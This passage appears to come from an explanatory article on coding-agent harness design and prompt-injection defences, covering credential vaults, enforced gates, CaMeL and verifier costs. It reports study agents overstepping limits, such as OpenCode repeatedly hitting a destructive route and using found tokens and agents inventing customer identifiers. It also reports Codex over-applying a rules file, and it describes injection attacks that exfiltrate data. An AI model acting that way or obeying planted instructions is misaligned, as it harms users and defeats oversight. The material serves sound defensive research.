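| Sandbox | Runs code and edits files | `provision`, `execute` | The harness reports an error to Claude and can start a new sandbox |

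The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. The sandbox can therefore be a container at Anthropic, a machine in a customer's private network, or several of these at once. Under the first design, a customer who wanted Claude to work inside a private network had to run the harness there or connect that network to Anthropic's.

### Two crashes and a call to an outside service

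Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test and then comment on the matching ticket in an issue tracker. The container fails while the tests are running. The harness catches the failure and passes it to Claude as a tool error. If Claude retries, the harness starts a new container from a standard recipe. Any edits saved only in the old container are presumably lost, but the log still contains the calls that made them, so the agent can repeat them.

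Next, the harness crashes. A new harness starts with the session's ID, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The user loses no history because the harness kept nothing important in memory.

The harness could still fail after the tracker has accepted the comment but before the log has recorded the result. The log then wouldn't show whether the comment was posted, and if the new harness tried again, it could post it twice. Anthropic's post doesn't discuss this case. Programmers often handle it by attaching an idempotency key to the request, a unique label that lets a service recognise and ignore repeats, but the service has to support such keys.

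To post the comment, Claude calls the tracker's tool through a proxy, a program that forwards requests. The proxy receives a token that identifies the session, uses it to fetch the tracker's credential from a secure vault, and makes the call. Claude gets the result, but neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds the credential.

For code repositories, Anthropic instead uses the repository's access token to copy the code while setting up the sandbox, and connects the token to Git, the program that tracks changes. The agent can then fetch and upload code without handling the token. Anthropic says the token can't be reached from the sandbox, but doesn't explain what stops other code in the sandbox from reading it out of Git's settings.

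### A shorter wait for the first token

The redesign also made sessions start faster. Previously, every session had to wait for its container to start and copy the repository, even if the agent never needed either. Now Claude can begin as soon as the harness has read the log, and the harness starts a container only when a tool call requires one.

The median wait for the first token of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait, which only one session in 20 exceeds, fell by over 90%. Anthropic doesn't give the times in seconds. A session that needs a container still has to wait for it later, so the total time for a coding task probably fell by much less.

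### Limits that don't depend on the model

If a credential is in a vault that the sandbox can't reach, the model can't read it, however it reasons. Anthropic decided against relying on narrower permissions for credentials left in the container, because that would mean assuming that Claude can't do much with a limited token, and that assumption weakens as models improve. An instruction never to read the credentials would have been weaker still, since it works only if the model obeys it.

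The vault protects the credential from theft, but it doesn't prevent misuse. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection can still send the proxy any request the tracker's tool allows during that session.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with an enforced limit. The rules were a 278-word `AGENTS.md`-style file, and the limit was a gate, a model-free filter that blocked listed requests to a mock service. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small programs. All except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations: a forbidden route around a service that had refused a request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send an access token elsewhere, and a recommendation to install an invented software package. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts.

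| Condition | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, no rules file | 45 | 3 runs tried to cross, all blocked |
| Gate, rules file | 45 | 2 runs tried to cross, all blocked |
| No gate, neutral file without rules | 60 | 4 runs crossed |
| No gate, package temptation only, with or without the rules file | 30 | None crossed |

OpenCode made all five blocked attempts. In one of them it sent seven requests to the destructive route before giving up.

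Even without the gate, the agents rarely misbehaved, with four crossings in 60 runs (6.7%). If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The gate explains why no crossings occurred behind it, but the rate without it was low mostly because of the agents' own behavior.

Dhuri declined to judge whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour at these boundaries. The plan required at least 20 runs per condition for each temptation, but there were only 15 because the credit for Gemini CLI ran out. A script error had also put every run with the rules file behind the gate for three of the four temptations, along with every run without a file, so it is unknown how often those runs would have crossed the boundaries without the gate.

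The file may have had some effect. In all five relevant runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried to use one only once, and the gate blocked it. But the file also had an effect Dhuri hadn't intended. Its instructions were to do exactly what each task asked and to require an idempotency key for any request that a program might repeat. Codex added the key to routes whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points with the same file.

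Dhuri cites a more direct comparison from ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in instruction files into checks outside the model. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with the checks in place and 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt.

A written rule can also look as strong as an enforced one until it is tested under different conditions. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a hardened prompt that let no attacks through in the paper's own test. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, 1.9% of attacks succeeded against the same prompt, compared with 4.3% against an undefended agent. A defence that included a gate on tool calls reduced the attack success rate to 0.5%, though completed tasks fell from 86.6% to 79.7%.

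Stricter limits can reduce an agent's performance on legitimate tasks. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the security settings of six coding harnesses with one model. Network isolation cut the rate of successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but scores on the legitimate tasks fell by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode cut the rate from 8.3% to 0.8%, and scores fell by 34.0 points.

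### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind described in 2025, fixes the permitted tool calls before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, whereas a gate needs a list of forbidden requests. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL builds on a two-model design he proposed in 2023. In that design, a privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text.

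In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to the client named in them. With simplified names, the plan might be:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
client = ask_reader("What is the client's email address?", notes)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the decisions.", notes)
send_email(to=client, body=summary)
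```

`ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the project archive, the quarantined model may well treat it as a real instruction, but the plan contains no call that deletes anything. The privileged model never receives the notes, so the hidden instruction can't change the plan.

The notes could also contain a false address for the client. The plan would stay the same, but the summary would go to the attacker. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks where every value came from. A policy might allow emails to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others. The interpreter would detect that the address came from an untrusted file and apply that policy before the email went out.

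*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee precisely. The privileged model writes a program π(*q*, *d*) from the user's request *q* and the trusted description of the tools *d*, and every tool call in the run has to follow a path in that program. Untrusted results can't add a new path, but they can affect which branch runs and what values the calls contain, so policies have to cover the values.

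Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL's guarantee has no formal proof and give two examples of leaks. In one, the interpreter marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. If a secret bank balance causes the program to skip the change, the variable stays unmarked, even though its value now reveals something about the balance.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of agents that each ran CaMeL, in which one fetched job applicants' details from a database and another sent messages. An instruction planted in the database reached the second agent as part of its request, so that agent's privileged model treated it as trusted and emailed the data to an outsider. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. A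 version that passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel stopped all the attacks in their tests. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against all the frontier models tested that way.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, on 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

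Those tests ran without any policies on values. According to Garby and colleagues, switching on CaMeL's policies halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. *Kairos* (2026) reports a similar loss for one model with the policies on. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 87.0% to 40.4%, while the share of successful attacks fell from 28.3% to 0.4%. Kairos is a rival defence, so its developers had a reason to show CaMeL's drawbacks.

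Much of the loss probably occurs because the privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. It therefore needs an exact description of what each tool returns, and it can't plan a task whose steps are in the untrusted text, such as "do everything on the to-do list Maria sent me". Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for every window or pop-up that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

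### How the cost varies with the number of turns

Checking each action takes time and reduces the number of tasks completed. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax*, using τ-bench's customer-service tasks and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the strictest version, the model planned a step, proposed an action, and checked it against the company's policy. If the check rejected the action, the model could revise it up to three times in that turn.

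The table gives the share of airline tasks that GPT-OSS-20B had completed by a given turn, where a turn is one exchange with the customer or the tools.

| Turns | No check | Policy check | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.0% | 9.3% | −6.7 |
| 10 | 22.7% | 20.7% | −2.0 |
| 15 | 22.7% | 22.0% | −0.7 |

When few turns were available, planning and checking reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a third. By 15 turns the difference was well within the variation between runs, so the extra steps mostly delayed success. They still used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens across both models and both kinds of task. The experiment varied the number of turns, not the length of the tasks, so it doesn't show how planning and checking would affect a coding agent that works for hours.

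Few of the completed tasks were safe. At most 5.3% of runs in any setting reached the right result without breaking a rule. The check caught as many as 94% of forbidden actions, but the models rarely found a permitted way to finish. When the check rejected three attempts in a row, the harness let the third through, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs.

Many violations involved made-up identifiers. In one shop task without the check, a customer hesitated to give personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 instead, which the test environment accepted. Sah and colleagues propose that a program reject any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session, which would replace a model's judgment with an enforced limit.

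*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the figures come from a single study. It cites two other benchmarks with a similar gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. In one, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

### Why isolation isn't enough

An agent without network access or credentials can do little damage, but it also can't update a ticket or publish a fix. Anthropic's customers wanted Claude inside their private networks because their work was there. Each service a developer connects makes the agent more useful and increases the damage that a mistake or an attacker could do.

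Someone also has to configure the limits for each new tool. The gate in *The Same Zero* was supposed to check email recipients against a list. It looked for fields such as `recipient` and `to`, but AgentDojo's email tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, so the gate skipped the check without raising an error. CaMeL's developers concede that users have to write and maintain its policies, and that asking users about exceptions could bring back approval fatigue. Willison, who likes the design, is nervous about any system that requires this of ordinary users.

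*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a way to automate some of this work. A model that sees only the user's request lists the files and websites named in it, along with a permission for each (read, modify or delete). A program then removes any file or website that doesn't appear word for word in the request. This suits requests that include file names, but "clean up old branches" doesn't contain a name the program could match.

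Some tools are too general for a limit on tool calls to help much. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that work through a command line and found no measurable drop in successful attacks. *INFUSE* doesn't extend this finding to other versions of CaMeL. One possible reason is that a single command-line tool can read, send or delete almost anything, so a plan that permits the tool rules out very little.

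Finally, a permitted action can be the wrong one. Foerster and colleagues found that misleading content on a screen could steer an agent down the wrong branch of a plan that CaMeL had otherwise protected. A vault and a proxy can't prevent this kind of error, because the proxy forwards a permitted request to close a ticket even if it's the wrong ticket. Catching the mistake requires comparing the request with what the user wanted, as auto mode's classifier tries to do, and that again depends on the judgment of a model or a person.
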